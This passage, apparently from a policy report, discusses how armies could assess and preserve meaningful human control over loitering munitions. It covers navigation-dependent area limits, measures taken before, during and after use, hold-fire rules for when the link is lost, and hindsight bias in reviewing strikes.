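A limit on area is less dependable than a limit on time. The munition needs only a clock to keep to a ten-minute limit, but it needs its position to stay within four square kilometres, and jamming can disrupt satellite navigation. Assessors should therefore test whether the munition stays within its limits when its navigation fails, and not count a limit as control merely because the commander has entered it. Even when both limits work, the munition can still attack a decoy inside the area before the ten minutes are up.

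### Before, during and after

These problems affect different measures at different times:

| Time | What assessors could measure | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | How often the system holds fire with and without a link; what each person understands about the mission; how much time the operator needs and has; how well the army discovers its own mistakes | What the enemy will do |
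| During use | Whether the link works; which software is running; warnings, aborts and reaction times | Whether the strikes are right |
| Afterwards | What the munition hit and whom it harmed; whether the team followed its rules; capacity; what the crew remember | Strikes that nobody can investigate |

Control that people exercise before launch must also be tested before launch, because they can't correct the munition once the link is lost. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues at TNO, 2023) treats meaningful human control as a core objective for defence technology. A commander could apply this by launching the munition only if the crew had passed trials with the current version, on a similar mission and with the link cut at a random moment.

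Measurements taken during use are more valuable for warning that control has weakened than for scoring it. If the link drops or several munitions dive at once, the operator is less able to intervene, regardless of the score from the last exercise. The army could agree beforehand that its remaining munitions should then hold fire. A munition that has already lost contact would need that rule in its software before launch.

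George and colleagues point out that analysing crashes afterwards misses details of how driver and automation interact in real time, and the same applies to strikes. Van den Bosch and colleagues tried to recover some of this by showing participants four of their earlier decisions and asking how content they were with them, given what they had known at the time. An army could do this with an operator's recorded video, but it should ask her before she learns the result, since a strike that killed a family will look like an obvious mistake to anyone who knows the outcome.

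Investigators can establish how often real strikes went wrong only after the fact, so a capacity score always describes past missions. A score from March is useful to a commander launching a munition in April only to the extent that the munition, its crew and the enemy's methods have not changed.
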